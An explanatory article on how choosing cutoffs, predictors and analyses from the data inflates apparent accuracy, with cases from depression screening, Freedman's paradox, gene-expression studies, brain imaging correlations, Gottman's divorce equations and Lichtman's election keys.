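The shuffled data show why the estimate needs shrinking. The true effect was zero in all 100 data sets, but none of the estimates was near zero, because the search always picks a cutoff where the two groups happen to differ.

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95 per cent of studies. Holländer and colleagues tested this on simulated studies of 100 patients each. When the marker had no effect, the ordinary interval around the best cutoff contained the true value only 59.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 75.2 per cent when the true risk ratio was 1.35 and 94.4 per cent when it was 1.65, so the intervals were least reliable for useless and weak markers. The simulation's assumption that risk jumps at one particular value also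 favoured the method. For most markers risk probably rises gradually, in which case there is no true cutoff to find.

Searching for a cutoff also makes a real effect harder to detect, even when researchers correct for the search. At a true ratio of 1.65, the corrected p-value was significant in 44.9 per cent of the simulated studies. A single test at the right cutoff, chosen in advance, would have been significant about 70 per cent of the time, based on the standard error that Holländer and colleagues give. The uncorrected p-value was significant in 90.8 per cent of the studies, but also in 43.2 per cent of the studies of a useless marker.

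Studies tend to arrive at different cutoffs because chance variation differs from one data set to the next. In 1994, Altman and three colleagues reviewed the research on S-phase fraction in breast cancer and found 19 different cutoffs, ranging from 2.6 to 15 per cent. A later meta-analysis of cathepsin D, another breast cancer marker, covered 12 studies with 12 different cutoffs. Such studies are very hard to combine, because a patient who counts as "high" in one may count as "low" in another.

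### Depression scores and the Youden index

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests usually care more about sensitivity and specificity than p-values. A lower cutoff detects more true cases but wrongly flags more healthy people, so researchers need a way to balance the two. The most common is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test. The training-course modeller's final rule had an index of 0.53 on the people she used to build it (0.78 + 0.75 − 1) and 0.20 on the next intake (0.60 + 0.60 − 1).

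Choosing the cutoff with the highest Youden index is also a search for the best result. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect of this search on results from a widely used questionnaire with nine questions and a score from 0 to 27. They pooled 100 studies and treated the 44,503 participants as the whole population. Of these, 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. The best cutoff in that population was 8, with 80.4 per cent sensitivity and 82.0 per cent specificity.

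Levis and colleagues then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people, as if each were a separate study, and found the best cutoff in each. These cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21. Only 17 per cent matched the right cutoff of 8, and fewer than half were within a point of it. With 1,000 people per sample, the best cutoffs still ranged from 5 to 11, and 33 per cent were 8.

The table shows the average error in percentage points, compared with the true figures for a cutoff of 8.

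| People per sample | Sensitivity, best cutoff in the sample | Specificity, best cutoff in the sample | Sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With a cutoff fixed in advance, even the estimates from the small samples were about right on average. Individual estimates could still be far off, but some were too high and others too low.

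Picking the cutoff from the data inflates sensitivity more than specificity because few people are depressed. A sample of 100 contains about ten depressed people, so reclassifying one of them changes the sensitivity by about ten points. Reclassifying one of the roughly 90 people without depression changes the specificity by only about one point. The cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity will therefore depend mostly on chance variation in the ten depressed people's scores.

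Even in samples where the selected cutoff was the correct one, 8, the estimated sensitivity was too high on average. A cutoff of 8 is most likely to be selected in samples where it happens to perform unusually well, so estimating its sensitivity from those same samples tends to inflate it.

The table also understates how much accuracy would drop in new patients. In samples of 100, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) came out 7 points higher than a cutoff of 8 achieves in the population. No other cutoff does better in the population, and most of the samples produced a different one, so the average drop in new patients must be more than 7 points.

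Samples of 100 or 200 are normal in this field. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. About three quarters of the studies found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40 per cent of those recommended using the new cutoff in their population. The best cutoff varied just as widely among the simulated studies, which all drew on the same population. Such differences can therefore arise by chance, though they may sometimes reflect real differences between populations, as researchers often claim when they say, for example, that hospital patients need a different cutoff from students.

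Researchers also have to choose a criterion for the best cutoff. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) lists three alternatives to the Youden index, one of which maximises the product of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose one cutoff has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent, and another has 77 per cent for both. The first scores higher on the Youden index (0.55 against 0.54), but the second has the higher product (0.59 against 0.57). A researcher who tries several criteria has one more choice to make after seeing the results.

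Different methods can choose very different cutoffs from the same data. Porthun and Wienke (2025), in *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers*, applied several methods to the heart rates of 500 heart attack patients and got cutoffs that ranged from 76 to 100 beats per minute. Raising the cutoff from 83 to 100 reduced the upper group from 265 patients to 125.

### What a split costs even with a fixed cutoff

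A cutoff chosen in advance does not bias the result, but it still wastes information. Someone who scores 9 on the depression questionnaire is nearly the same as someone who scores 10, and very different from someone who scores 25. But with a cutoff of 10, the analysis treats scores of 9 and 10 as different and scores of 10 and 25 as identical.

Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, write that splitting a variable at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. The figure comes from a result by the psychologist Jacob Cohen. If a measure follows a normal curve, the split version has a correlation of about 0.80 with the original. Squaring that gives 0.64, so the split keeps about 64 per cent of the information. According to *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, the loss grows as the cutoff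 moves away from the middle. A cutoff one standard deviation above the mean keeps only about 44 per cent.

Becher, Sauerbrei and Becher (2026), in *Loss of power by degree of heaping in covariables*, confirm by simulation that a median split reduces the effective sample size to around 70 per cent. They also give a real example, from a study of stroke in 402 people who smoked and drank. The total amount of alcohol they had drunk was just significant as a continuous measure (p = 0.049), but after a split at the median of 115 litres, the p-value was 0.84. The p-value rose so much because the split grouped a few people who had drunk enormous amounts with people just over 115 litres. Rounding everybody's total to the nearest 200 litres barely changed the result (p = 0.051), so the loss comes much more from having only two groups than from imprecision.

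A split can also hide a relationship that isn't a straight line. Polley and Dignam examined the ratio of two kinds of white blood cell in 605 breast cancer patients. The ratio had a very strong association with death in a model that allowed a curve (p < 0.0001), but no significant association when it was split at the median (p = 0.27). When they tried 200 cutoffs for predicting relapse-free survival from the same ratio, the p-values ran from nearly 0 to 0.53, and moving the cutoff slightly changed them drastically.

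Splitting causes a different problem when the measure is only a control. If researchers adjust for age by dividing people into under-50s and over-50s, each group still contains a wide range of ages, so age can still distort the comparison. Altman and Royston warn that a substantial part of the distortion may remain.

The loss from using cutoffs can be too small to notice in practice. *Development and internal validation of a new Varicose Vein Recurrence Score* compares two versions of a model built on 10,142 operations. One kept body mass index and vein diameter continuous, and the other split body mass index at 30 and vein diameter at 7 millimetres. The C-statistic is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient whose veins come back than to one whose veins don't. After correction for optimism, it was 0.752 for the continuous version and 0.744 for the split one. But this data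 set was very large, and the same loss of information can ruin a study of 100 cases.

The simplest alternative is to keep the measure continuous. Researchers can estimate how much the risk changes with each extra point, and use a curve if a straight line doesn't fit. This avoids searching for a cutoff and losing information, and it makes studies easier to compare. However, a researcher could still search through many possible curves.

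### Cutoffs for decisions

Doctors have to decide whether to operate, and screening programmes have to decide whom to call back. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, accepts that such decisions require categories but points out that the statistical analysis does not. Researchers can therefore analyse the measure as a continuous variable and set a cutoff afterwards for those making the decisions.

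The best cutoff depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends high sensitivity when screening for a dangerous or fast-growing disease, and high specificity when a positive result leads to risky treatment. The Youden index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight regardless of these consequences. If 100 people in 1,000 are depressed, each extra percentage point of sensitivity detects one more depressed person, and each extra percentage point of specificity spares nine people a false alarm. Maximising the index therefore treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms.

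It makes more sense to decide first how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If it is four times as bad, acting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above one in five. A model that estimates each person's risk from the continuous score then gives the scores that correspond to a risk above that level. The estimated risks still come from the data and may be wrong, but nobody has picked the cutoff because it made the test look accurate.

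Researchers usually defend simple cutoffs as convenient. *The Prediction of Extended Hospital Length of Stay*, a study of patients recovering from pituitary surgery, uses the Youden index to find a cutoff for each continuous predictor, then builds its main model with those cutoffs on the same patients. The paper acknowledges the loss of information but explains that the aim was a tool doctors could use at the bedside. That is a good reason to have cutoffs, but it doesn't justify tuning them to the patients used to build the model, because a round number would be just as easy to use.

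*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* makes a better case for cutoffs, in a study of a coronary care unit. When only a few patients have the outcome, there may not be enough data to estimate a curve reliably, and a threshold set in advance on clinical grounds can be more stable. Some measures already have an accepted cutoff, such as a body mass index of 25 for being overweight. An established cutoff may not be the best one for a particular group of patients, but its accuracy in a new study won't be inflated by choosing the cutoff from that study's data.

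A new marker has no established cutoff, so researchers can choose one using data from their own patients, as long as they test it on other patients. Polley and Dignam give the example of a 21-gene test for the risk that breast cancer will return. Its developers used patients from one clinical trial to set the boundaries between low, intermediate and high risk at scores of 18 and 31, then tested those boundaries on patients from another trial.

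## How much does picking the variables from the data inflate a model's accuracy?

How much picking the variables from the data inflates a model's accuracy depends mainly on the number of candidate predictors and the number of cases. A search for the best predictors has more chances of finding a match by luck than a search for the best cutoff, because neighbouring cutoffs give nearly the same result, while two predictors may be unrelated.

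### The best of a hundred useless predictors

Suppose a researcher measures 100 variables in each of 50 people, and the true correlation between each variable and the outcome is zero. The sample correlations will still differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√50, or 0.14 (the standard error). The researcher keeps the variable with the strongest sample correlation, positive or negative.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how large the strongest correlation in such a search tends to be. If the predictors are independent and the sample is large, it behaves like the largest of 100 absolute values from a standard normal curve, divided by the square root of the number of cases. The largest of 100 such values averages about 2.75, compared with 0.80 for a single value. With 50 cases, dividing 2.75 by √50 gives a correlation of about 0.39.

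If the researcher had chosen that predictor in advance, a correlation of 0.39 would have a p-value of about 0.005. The predictor seems to explain 15 per cent of the variation in the outcome (0.39²), but it will explain none of it in new people, so the optimism is the full 15 percentage points.

The search can also miss a predictor that works. *Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* (2013) proves that, with enough candidates, a noise variable can correlate with the outcome more strongly than any of the true predictors. For example, if one predictor with a true correlation of 0.3 is tested alongside 1,000 useless ones in a sample of 50, the strongest useless one will typically reach a sample correlation of 0.46, and the real predictor will rank first in only about one study in ten.

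Combining several noise variables makes the match even closer. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes simulations with 60 cases and 6,400 unrelated variables, in which the best combination of four variables was practically indistinguishable from an unrelated fifth. If the fifth were a gene that causes a disease, researchers could not use the data to tell it apart from a combination of four irrelevant genes.

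### Freedman's experiment

Researchers often narrow a long list of predictors by fitting a model with all of them, dropping the weak ones and fitting it again. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman tested this procedure on pure noise in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*. He used linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, choosing the weights that minimize the total squared error.

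1. Generate 100 cases with 50 predictors and an outcome, all of them independent random numbers.
2. Fit a regression with all 50 predictors.
3. Keep only the predictors with a p-value below 0.25.
4. Fit a second regression to the same 100 cases, using only the survivors.

Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times and reported these averages. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model seems to explain. The F-test checks whether the predictors as a group do better than useless ones would. If they don't, F should be close to 1.

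| | All 50 predictors | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

In the first regression, 50 useless predictors seem to explain half of the variation. With p useless predictors and n cases, R² averages p/(n − 1), which here is 50/99. Each extra predictor fits a little more noise, and 99 of them would fit the 100 cases perfectly. But the F-test accounts for the number of predictors, so a researcher who stopped at this regression would not be misled. The test's p-values average 0.50, as they should when the predictors are unrelated to the outcome.

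The second regression lacks this protection. About a quarter of the 50 predictors survive by luck, and these 12 or 13 retain around three fifths of the original R². The F-test compares that fit with what a dozen predictors chosen in advance would achieve, so the result looks highly significant. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook that also repeats the experiment 1,000 times, reports a somewhat higher R² for the second regression, around 0.37. Its p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first regression but not in the second.

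Freedman concluded that when there are many unrelated variables and no clear theory, using standard methods uncritically will produce "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, examined how the same kind of search affects the estimated effects. They generated 40 cases with 20 predictors unrelated to the outcome and used stepwise selection, which adds or removes one predictor at a time according to its p-value. They set the threshold at 0.15, their statistical software's default. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the predictors in the final model contained the true value of zero only 41.9 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.05, the figure would be 0 per cent, because a predictor could be selected only if its interval excluded zero.

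Lukacs and colleagues also tested a predictor with a real but weak effect of 0.05. When stepwise selection included it, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true value, because the predictor was selected mostly in samples where chance had exaggerated its effect. They stress that stepwise selection is only an example, and that most ways of picking a single best model from a small sample would exaggerate effects in much the same way.

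Some researchers run the overall F-test first and look at individual predictors only if it is significant. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) calls this form of selective reporting pervasive and explains that it invalidates the usual guarantees for the reported results. In the simplest case, a model with one predictor, the F-test and the test of the predictor are the same test, so every effect that passes the first will be significant in the second, whether or not it is real.

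Researchers can also search for variables to control for. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) considers someone who searches a large pool of variables for one to add to an existing regression. As the pool grows, it becomes almost certain to contain a variable that turns a positive effect into a significant negative one, or the reverse. The added variable can also be significant, which makes it look as if it belongs in the model.

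### What each predictor costs

Even when researchers choose their predictors in advance, a model fits the data used to build it better than new data. For linear regression, a simple formula gives the difference.

Write each outcome as yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the true average for a case like this one and εᵢ is noise with variance σ². The model predicts ŷᵢ. Now imagine measuring every outcome again, with the same μᵢ but fresh noise. The expected squared errors (E stands for the expected value) are:

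- on the fresh outcomes: σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²
- on the outcomes used to fit the model: σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

The covariance, Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), measures how much a prediction moves with the outcome it was fitted to. If noise pushes someone's outcome up, the fitted prediction rises part of the way with it, which makes the error look smaller. Noise in new outcomes did not influence the model, so the first line has no covariance term. Averaged over all n cases, the two errors differ by 2/n times the sum of the covariances.

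The simplest model predicts the sample average for everybody. Each outcome makes up 1/n of that average, so each covariance is σ²/n, and all n of them add up to σ². Every further weight that the regression estimates adds another σ². With p fitted weights, counting the average as one, the sum is pσ² and the optimism is:

2σ²p/n

With 100 cases, 10 weights and a noise variance of 1, the optimism is 0.2. A model of the right form has an error of 0.9 on the data used to fit it and 1.1 on new outcomes for the same cases. With 50 weights, as in Freedman's first regression, the errors are 0.5 and 1.5. That model seems to explain half the variation, but it predicts new outcomes less accurately than using the true average for everybody, which would give an error of 1. For new people, whose predictors also differ, the model's error would be about 2.

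### What the search adds

The derivation up to the covariances works for any way of fitting a model, including one that searches for predictors first. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, uses it to measure the cost of the search. A method's effective degrees of freedom are the sum of its covariances divided by σ²:

df = Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) / σ²

The optimism is then 2σ²df/n, where df is the method's degrees of freedom. These measure how closely the method follows the noise, expressed as the number of weights an ordinary regression would need to follow it equally closely. For a regression with p weights and no search, df is p. Despite the similar name, these degrees of freedom are unrelated to researcher degrees of freedom.

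Searching the data for predictors gives a model a second way to fit noise. If chance raises some people's outcomes, the regression adjusts its weights to match, and the search is also more likely to select predictors on which those people happen to score high. This increases the covariances between people's outcomes and the model's predictions for them, even though the model has no more weights than one whose predictors were chosen in advance.

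In one of Tibshirani's simulations, with 20 cases and 10 candidate predictors, a search for the best subset picked slightly fewer than three predictors on average but used about nine degrees of freedom. The formula for predictors fixed in advance would estimate the optimism at about 0.3σ², but it was about 0.9σ².

Tibshirani cites an exact result, published by Ye in 1998, for useless predictors that are uncorrelated with each other. Suppose each candidate is given a random value from a standard normal distribution, and the values are squared. Choosing the best k predictors uses as many degrees of freedom as the expected sum of the k largest squares. For the best single predictor out of 100, this is about 7.7. If a researcher reports that one-predictor model without mentioning the other 99 candidates, its apparent accuracy is inflated nearly eight times as much as a reader would assume. Tibshirani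 also calculates that with 100 useless candidates, the search adds the most degrees of freedom when about 32 of them end up in the model, nearly 50 on top of the 32 for the predictors themselves.

The inflation can also be close to zero. When Tibshirani gave 10 of the 100 predictors very strong effects, a search that ended with 10 predictors added almost no degrees of freedom, because it found the same 10 in every data set. In Gelman and Loken's terms, the choice did not depend on the data. But when the search selected only about five of the 10, it added more than 30 degrees of freedom, because many sets of five were almost equally good and the choice among them depended on noise.

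The lasso, a popular method, selects predictors and shrinks their weights towards zero. If researchers fix the amount of shrinkage in advance, it exactly offsets the extra overfitting from selection, so the degrees of freedom equal the average number of predictors selected. If they use the lasso only to choose the predictors and then refit the model by ordinary regression, they lose this offset because refitting removes the shrinkage.

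Fan and colleagues did such a refit with data on 90 people, predicting the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. The lasso picked 25 of these, and an ordinary regression on those 25 gave a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and actual values. They call this "a remarkable fit" but ask whether the best 25 noise variables could do as well.

A rough calculation suggests that the correlation of 0.92 is no evidence that the 25 genes are related to the one they predict, though some of them may well be. If all 47,292 measurements were independent noise, the best one would typically explain 19 per cent of the variation. Adding the best remaining measurement 24 more times would leave less than 1 per cent unexplained, for a correlation above 0.99. Real genes overlap a great deal, so they amount to fewer independent variables, but even 1,000 independent noise variables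 would be enough to reach about 0.98.

### Choosing genes before cross-validating

Researchers who know about overfitting often check their models by cross-validation, which means repeatedly building a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. This works only if they repeat every step that used the outcomes. Many early studies of gene activity in cancer did it in the wrong order:

1. Compare thousands of genes between two groups of patients and keep the few that differ most.
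2. Leave out some of the patients, build a rule from the selected genes on the others, and test it on those left out.
3. Repeat step 2 until every patient has been left out once, and report the average error.

Step 1 had already used data from the patients left out in step 2 to choose the genes. Any useless gene on the list got there partly because its values in these patients happened to match their group, so the rule will tend to classify these patients correctly. This circularity is one form of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model while it is being built.

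The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, demonstrates this inflation with random data. They simulated 50 cases in two equal groups with 5,000 predictors unrelated to the groups, kept the 100 that correlated most strongly with group membership, and then cross-validated a simple rule based on those 100. The cross-validated error averaged 3 per cent, although any rule would have an expected error of 50 per cent on new cases.

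In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (2002), Ambroise and McLachlan showed that the same mistake had affected published results. Several teams had reported rules that used only a few genes and made almost no errors. One of the data sets came from patients with one of two types of leukaemia. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* cites it as an example of how inconsistent such results can be, because one team derived a set of 50 genes from it and another derived a set of eight.

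Ambroise and McLachlan applied the second team's selection method to the leukaemia data and to samples of colon tissue. When they chose the genes before cross-validation, using all the patients, the estimated error was about zero. When they chose the genes again in each round, using only the patients who weren't held out for testing, small sets of genes no longer gave an error of zero. The rules still did much better than guessing, because the groups differ in the activity of many genes. Circular analysis therefore exaggerated a real result, unlike in the textbook example, where there was no real result.

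### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

Brain imaging studies have even more variables to choose from. A scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and measures activity in each. In 2009 Edward Vul, Christine Harris, Piotr Winkielman and Harold Pashler questioned studies that had found correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and measures of personality or emotion. Their article circulated as *Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience* before the journal published it under a milder title.

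Vul and colleagues first argued that such correlations were too high to be credible. Two imprecise measures cannot correlate perfectly even if the things they measure do. They estimated that the highest correlation to expect was about 0.75, the square root of 0.8 × 0.7, based on typical reliabilities of 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for brain scans.

They then asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations. More than half had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation among those. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.68 to pass. The reported average must therefore be at least 0.68, even if the true correlation is 0.3 or zero.

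Matthew Lieberman, who had worked on some of the criticised research, replied with Elliot Berkman and Tor Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that the search across the brain was the only test, and that Vul and colleagues had mistaken the correlation reported afterwards for a second step when it only described what the test had found. In their simulation, samples of the usual size rarely produced large correlations from noise alone. They accepted that picking the strongest voxels biases the estimates upwards, but they disputed the ceiling of 0.75 and calculated from Vul and colleagues' own survey that the bias was only about 0.12.

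Lieberman and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that the findings were spurious, at least for studies that set a threshold strict enough for the number of voxels they searched. A strict threshold lets fewer useless voxels pass, but it also inflates the reported correlations more, because each voxel needs a higher correlation to pass. The estimate of 0.12 is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing different studies of different questions. These problems are acceptable if the goal is only to find where in the brain to look next, but measuring how well brain activity predicts personality requires a correlation from people whose data were not used to choose the voxels.

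The practice extended beyond personality research. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain imaging articles published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42 per cent of them. They could not tell whether this had affected the main conclusions without reanalysing the data.

### Few cases and many candidates

A researcher with 60 people and 20 candidate predictors can choose among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sets of predictors. If the researcher can also choose among three outcomes, two rules for excluding people and two ways of scoring the answers, there are about 12.6 million possible analyses.

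This number makes the problem look worse than it is, because all the million sets draw on the same 20 predictors. For the same outcome and the same people, no set can have a higher R² than the full model with all 20, which will average 20/59, or 0.34, if the predictors are useless. Choosing from many models built from a few predictors can therefore inflate accuracy less than choosing from a few models built from thousands of predictors.

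The ratio of candidate predictors to cases is a better guide. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992; a different Freedman), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, found that the false positive rate of stepwise selection becomes a practical concern once there is more than one candidate for every four cases. For 60 people, the limit would be 15 candidates, including those the researcher tried and dropped. The training-course modeller, with 12 questionnaire items and 60 people, was just within it, but she also used the data to choose her cutoff and exclusions, which this ratio does not count.

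The table shows the median strongest correlation when the candidate variables are independent of the outcome and of each other. The values come from the exact distribution for normal data, so the figure for 100 candidates and 50 cases is slightly lower than the approximate average of 0.39.

| Candidates | 20 cases | 50 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
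| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The number of cases matters more than the number of candidates. With 50 cases and 100 candidates, the strongest correlation is 0.38. Increasing the candidates to 10,000 raises it to 0.53, while increasing the cases to 500 instead lowers it to 0.12. The early gene studies and the brain imaging studies fall near the bottom left of the table, where a useless predictor can look better than almost any real one.

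More cases can therefore make up for a very long list of candidate variables. Keeping the strongest useless correlation below 0.1 in a typical study takes a little over 700 cases for 100 candidates and about 1,600 for 10,000.

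## What happened to well-known predictors when they were tried on new cases?

Researchers who search through 100 candidate variables need hundreds of cases to keep the effect of luck small, and some famous predictors were based on far fewer. The psychologist John Gottman based one of his equations for predicting divorce on 57 couples. The historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok used 31 elections to build their model of American presidential contests. Financial economists have decades of monthly share prices, but they have also tried hundreds of predictors on them.

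### Divorce

Gottman studied couples by filming them and scoring what they said and did. In a 1992 study, Buehlman, Gottman and Katz interviewed couples about their past, had them discuss a problem for 15 minutes, and scored them on seven dimensions. Three years later, they checked who had separated or divorced. According to Florida Tech's *Marital Predictions*, the scores correctly classified 94 per cent of the couples. The Gottman Institute, which Gottman founded with his wife, names disappointment with the marriage as the strongest single predictor.

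For a 1998 study, Gottman's team filmed newlyweds arguing for 15 minutes and reported 83 per cent accuracy in predicting the state of their marriages three to six years later. A 1999 University of Washington press release, *Men, women aren't that different, says leading marital researcher*, put his accuracy above 90 per cent. It announced a book in which Gottman claimed an average of 91 per cent over three studies, after listening to a couple for as little as five minutes. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes this passage from the book in a sceptical review on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

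In an article quoted in Good Authority's *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions, part 2*, the journalist Laurie Abraham explains that Gottman already knew which of the 57 couples had divorced when he built the 1998 equation. He gave a computer these outcomes along with the scores from the films, and it produced the equation that best separated divorced, happy and unhappy couples. Abraham writes that he never tried an equation on a fresh sample, and that each new paper had a new equation. His figures therefore measure accuracy only on the couples used to build the equation.

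In *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation* (2001), Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep built an equation from basic facts such as the husband's and wife's education and employment, because they did not have Gottman's films. Their data did not record divorces, so they predicted which couples would score low on a measure of marital stability. Alexander reports that the equation was right for 90 per cent of the couples they built it on, about the same as Gottman's figure, but for 70 per cent of the couples they had kept aside.

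Alexander sees no reason why Gottman's accuracy would not fall just as far. It might, but the size of the drop depends on how many variables the researchers tried, how many couples they had and how strong the real effects are. Heyman and Slep's result shows that 90 per cent accuracy is easy to reach without observing anybody's marriage, but it doesn't show how well Gottman's equations would do on new couples.

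Even a genuine accuracy of 90 per cent would mean less than it seems to, because most couples in these studies stay together. Suppose the base rate, the share of couples who will divorce, is 160 in 1,000, and a rule has the same sensitivity and specificity. The table shows how many of the divorces it predicts would happen.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Predicted divorces | Correct predictions of divorce | Share correct |
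|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 228 | 144 | 63% |
| 80% | 296 | 128 | 43% |
| 70% | 364 | 112 | 31% |

The middle row is Abraham's example. She had to assume the error rates because Gottman had not published them. On the same assumption, the fall from 90 to 70 per cent that Heyman and Slep found would cut the share of divorce predictions that are correct from 63 to 31 per cent.

Predicting that none of the 1,000 couples would divorce would be right for 84 per cent of them but would miss every divorce. A commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog (2009) therefore argued that psychologists should never quote accuracy on its own. The statistician William Briggs makes a similar complaint in *Gladwell, Gottman, and Abraham on Predicting Divorce*, where he finds Gottman's predictions less accurate than a simple baseline rule.

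But a rule can have lower accuracy than this and still be informative. In the bottom row of the table, where accuracy is 70 per cent, 31 per cent of the couples predicted to divorce do so, compared with about 8 per cent of the others. Alexander dismisses 70 per cent as little better than chance, but this difference could help a researcher decide whom to study, although it would be a poor reason to tell a couple that their marriage was doomed.

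As one defence of the predictions, the Gottman Institute asks readers of its *Research FAQ* to imagine an urn with 130 white balls for the newlyweds who stayed married and 17 red ones for those who divorced. It puts the odds of sorting the balls blindly with 90 per cent accuracy at about 1 in 10¹⁹. But anyone who called every ball white would be right 88 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that Gottman committed himself to his choices before anyone saw the colours.

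The Gottman Institute says that Gottman predicted divorces in advance in six of his seven studies. It accepts that the first, in 1980, was "data mining", because he had no idea then what might cause divorce. In the others, it says, he began with a hypothesis about the factors that lead to divorce, predicted which couples would divorce, and then followed them to see if he was right.

This would answer the criticism if Gottman had fixed a complete equation, including its weights and cutoff, before he knew the outcomes. According to Abraham's account of the 1998 study, he did not. The Institute says that each later study added variables, so he was not just testing the old equation on new couples. Choosing the factors in advance helps because it rules out a search through every behaviour on the films. But if a computer then sets the weights to fit known outcomes, the equation will still fit some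 of the noise. This is a serious problem when there are few divorces to fit, and one of the studies had only seven among 56 couples.

The Institute also cites Gottman and Levenson's *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002) as an example of how Gottman tested rival models, and calls this work "true prediction". In the article, Gottman and Levenson call their model "post hoc" and put the word "predict" in quotation marks. They had followed 79 couples for 14 years, and they built the model on the 21 who divorced, to explain how long each marriage had lasted. The Institute's description leaves out that the article openly presented this work as exploratory.

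The FAQ also contains a much more modest claim. Its answer to whether Gottman can really predict divorce with 94 per cent accuracy is that he can say a couple is behaving like the couples who divorced in the 1992 study. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how many couples who behave that way will divorce.

Some measures seem to predict divorce in other samples. *Predicting marital distress and dissolution* (2006) followed 85 German couples from before their wedding until five years after it. Hostility and neuroticism distinguished those who separated or divorced from those who stayed married. Communication quality did not, but it did distinguish happy from unhappy couples among those who stayed together. The study tested ideas like Gottman's on new couples, but it did not test his equations.

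*Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* lists more recent machine-learning models with even higher accuracy, 98 or 99 per cent, based on questionnaires about the marriage. One widely used questionnaire draws on Gottman's therapy, and its data come from 84 divorced and 86 married participants. The divorced participants answered after their marriages had ended, so knowing the outcome can influence the answers that are supposed to predict it, a problem called leakage. Testing the model on other people from the same survey would not help, since their answers have the same problem.

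### The 13 Keys to the White House

Lichtman and Keilis-Borok published their election model in *Pattern recognition applied to presidential elections in the United States, 1860-1980* (1981). They adapted a method that Keilis-Borok had developed for predicting earthquakes. If the party holding the presidency (the incumbent party) won, they counted the election as stable, and if it lost, they counted it as an earthquake. The professional society INFORMS has described the procedure in several articles about Lichtman's forecasts:

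1. Start with a large set of yes–no questions about each election. INFORMS (2008) gives the number as nearly 200.
2. Choose the question that best separates the elections the incumbent party won from those it lost.
3. Add the question that improves the separation most, and continue until another question would add too little to be worth including.
4. Count the answers that go against the incumbent party, giving each question the same weight. If there are six or more, predict that it will lose.

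The current version has 13 questions, or keys, such as whether the economy is in recession, whether the sitting president is running, whether there has been a major scandal, and whether either candidate is charismatic. KCUR (2012), a radio station in Kansas City, reports that the threshold of six fitted every election from 1860 to 1980.

A search of this size could come close to that result with useless questions. Suppose a researcher tossed a coin to answer 200 questions about each of 31 elections, then reversed the questions that usually pointed the wrong way. The best question would typically match the result in 23 or 24 elections, and the best 13 would each be right about 70 per cent of the time. The simple majority of those 13 answers would be right about 94 per cent of the time, or in 29 of the 31 elections. The researcher could then try to fix the last two by moving the threshold or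 swapping a question.

The real keys are better than coin tosses, since recessions and scandals matter to voters. Weighting the keys equally also leaves less room for overfitting. Lichtman gives a different reason for equal weights in INFORMS's *Keys to the White House* (2020), saying that people would otherwise argue at every election about whether the weights had distorted the result.

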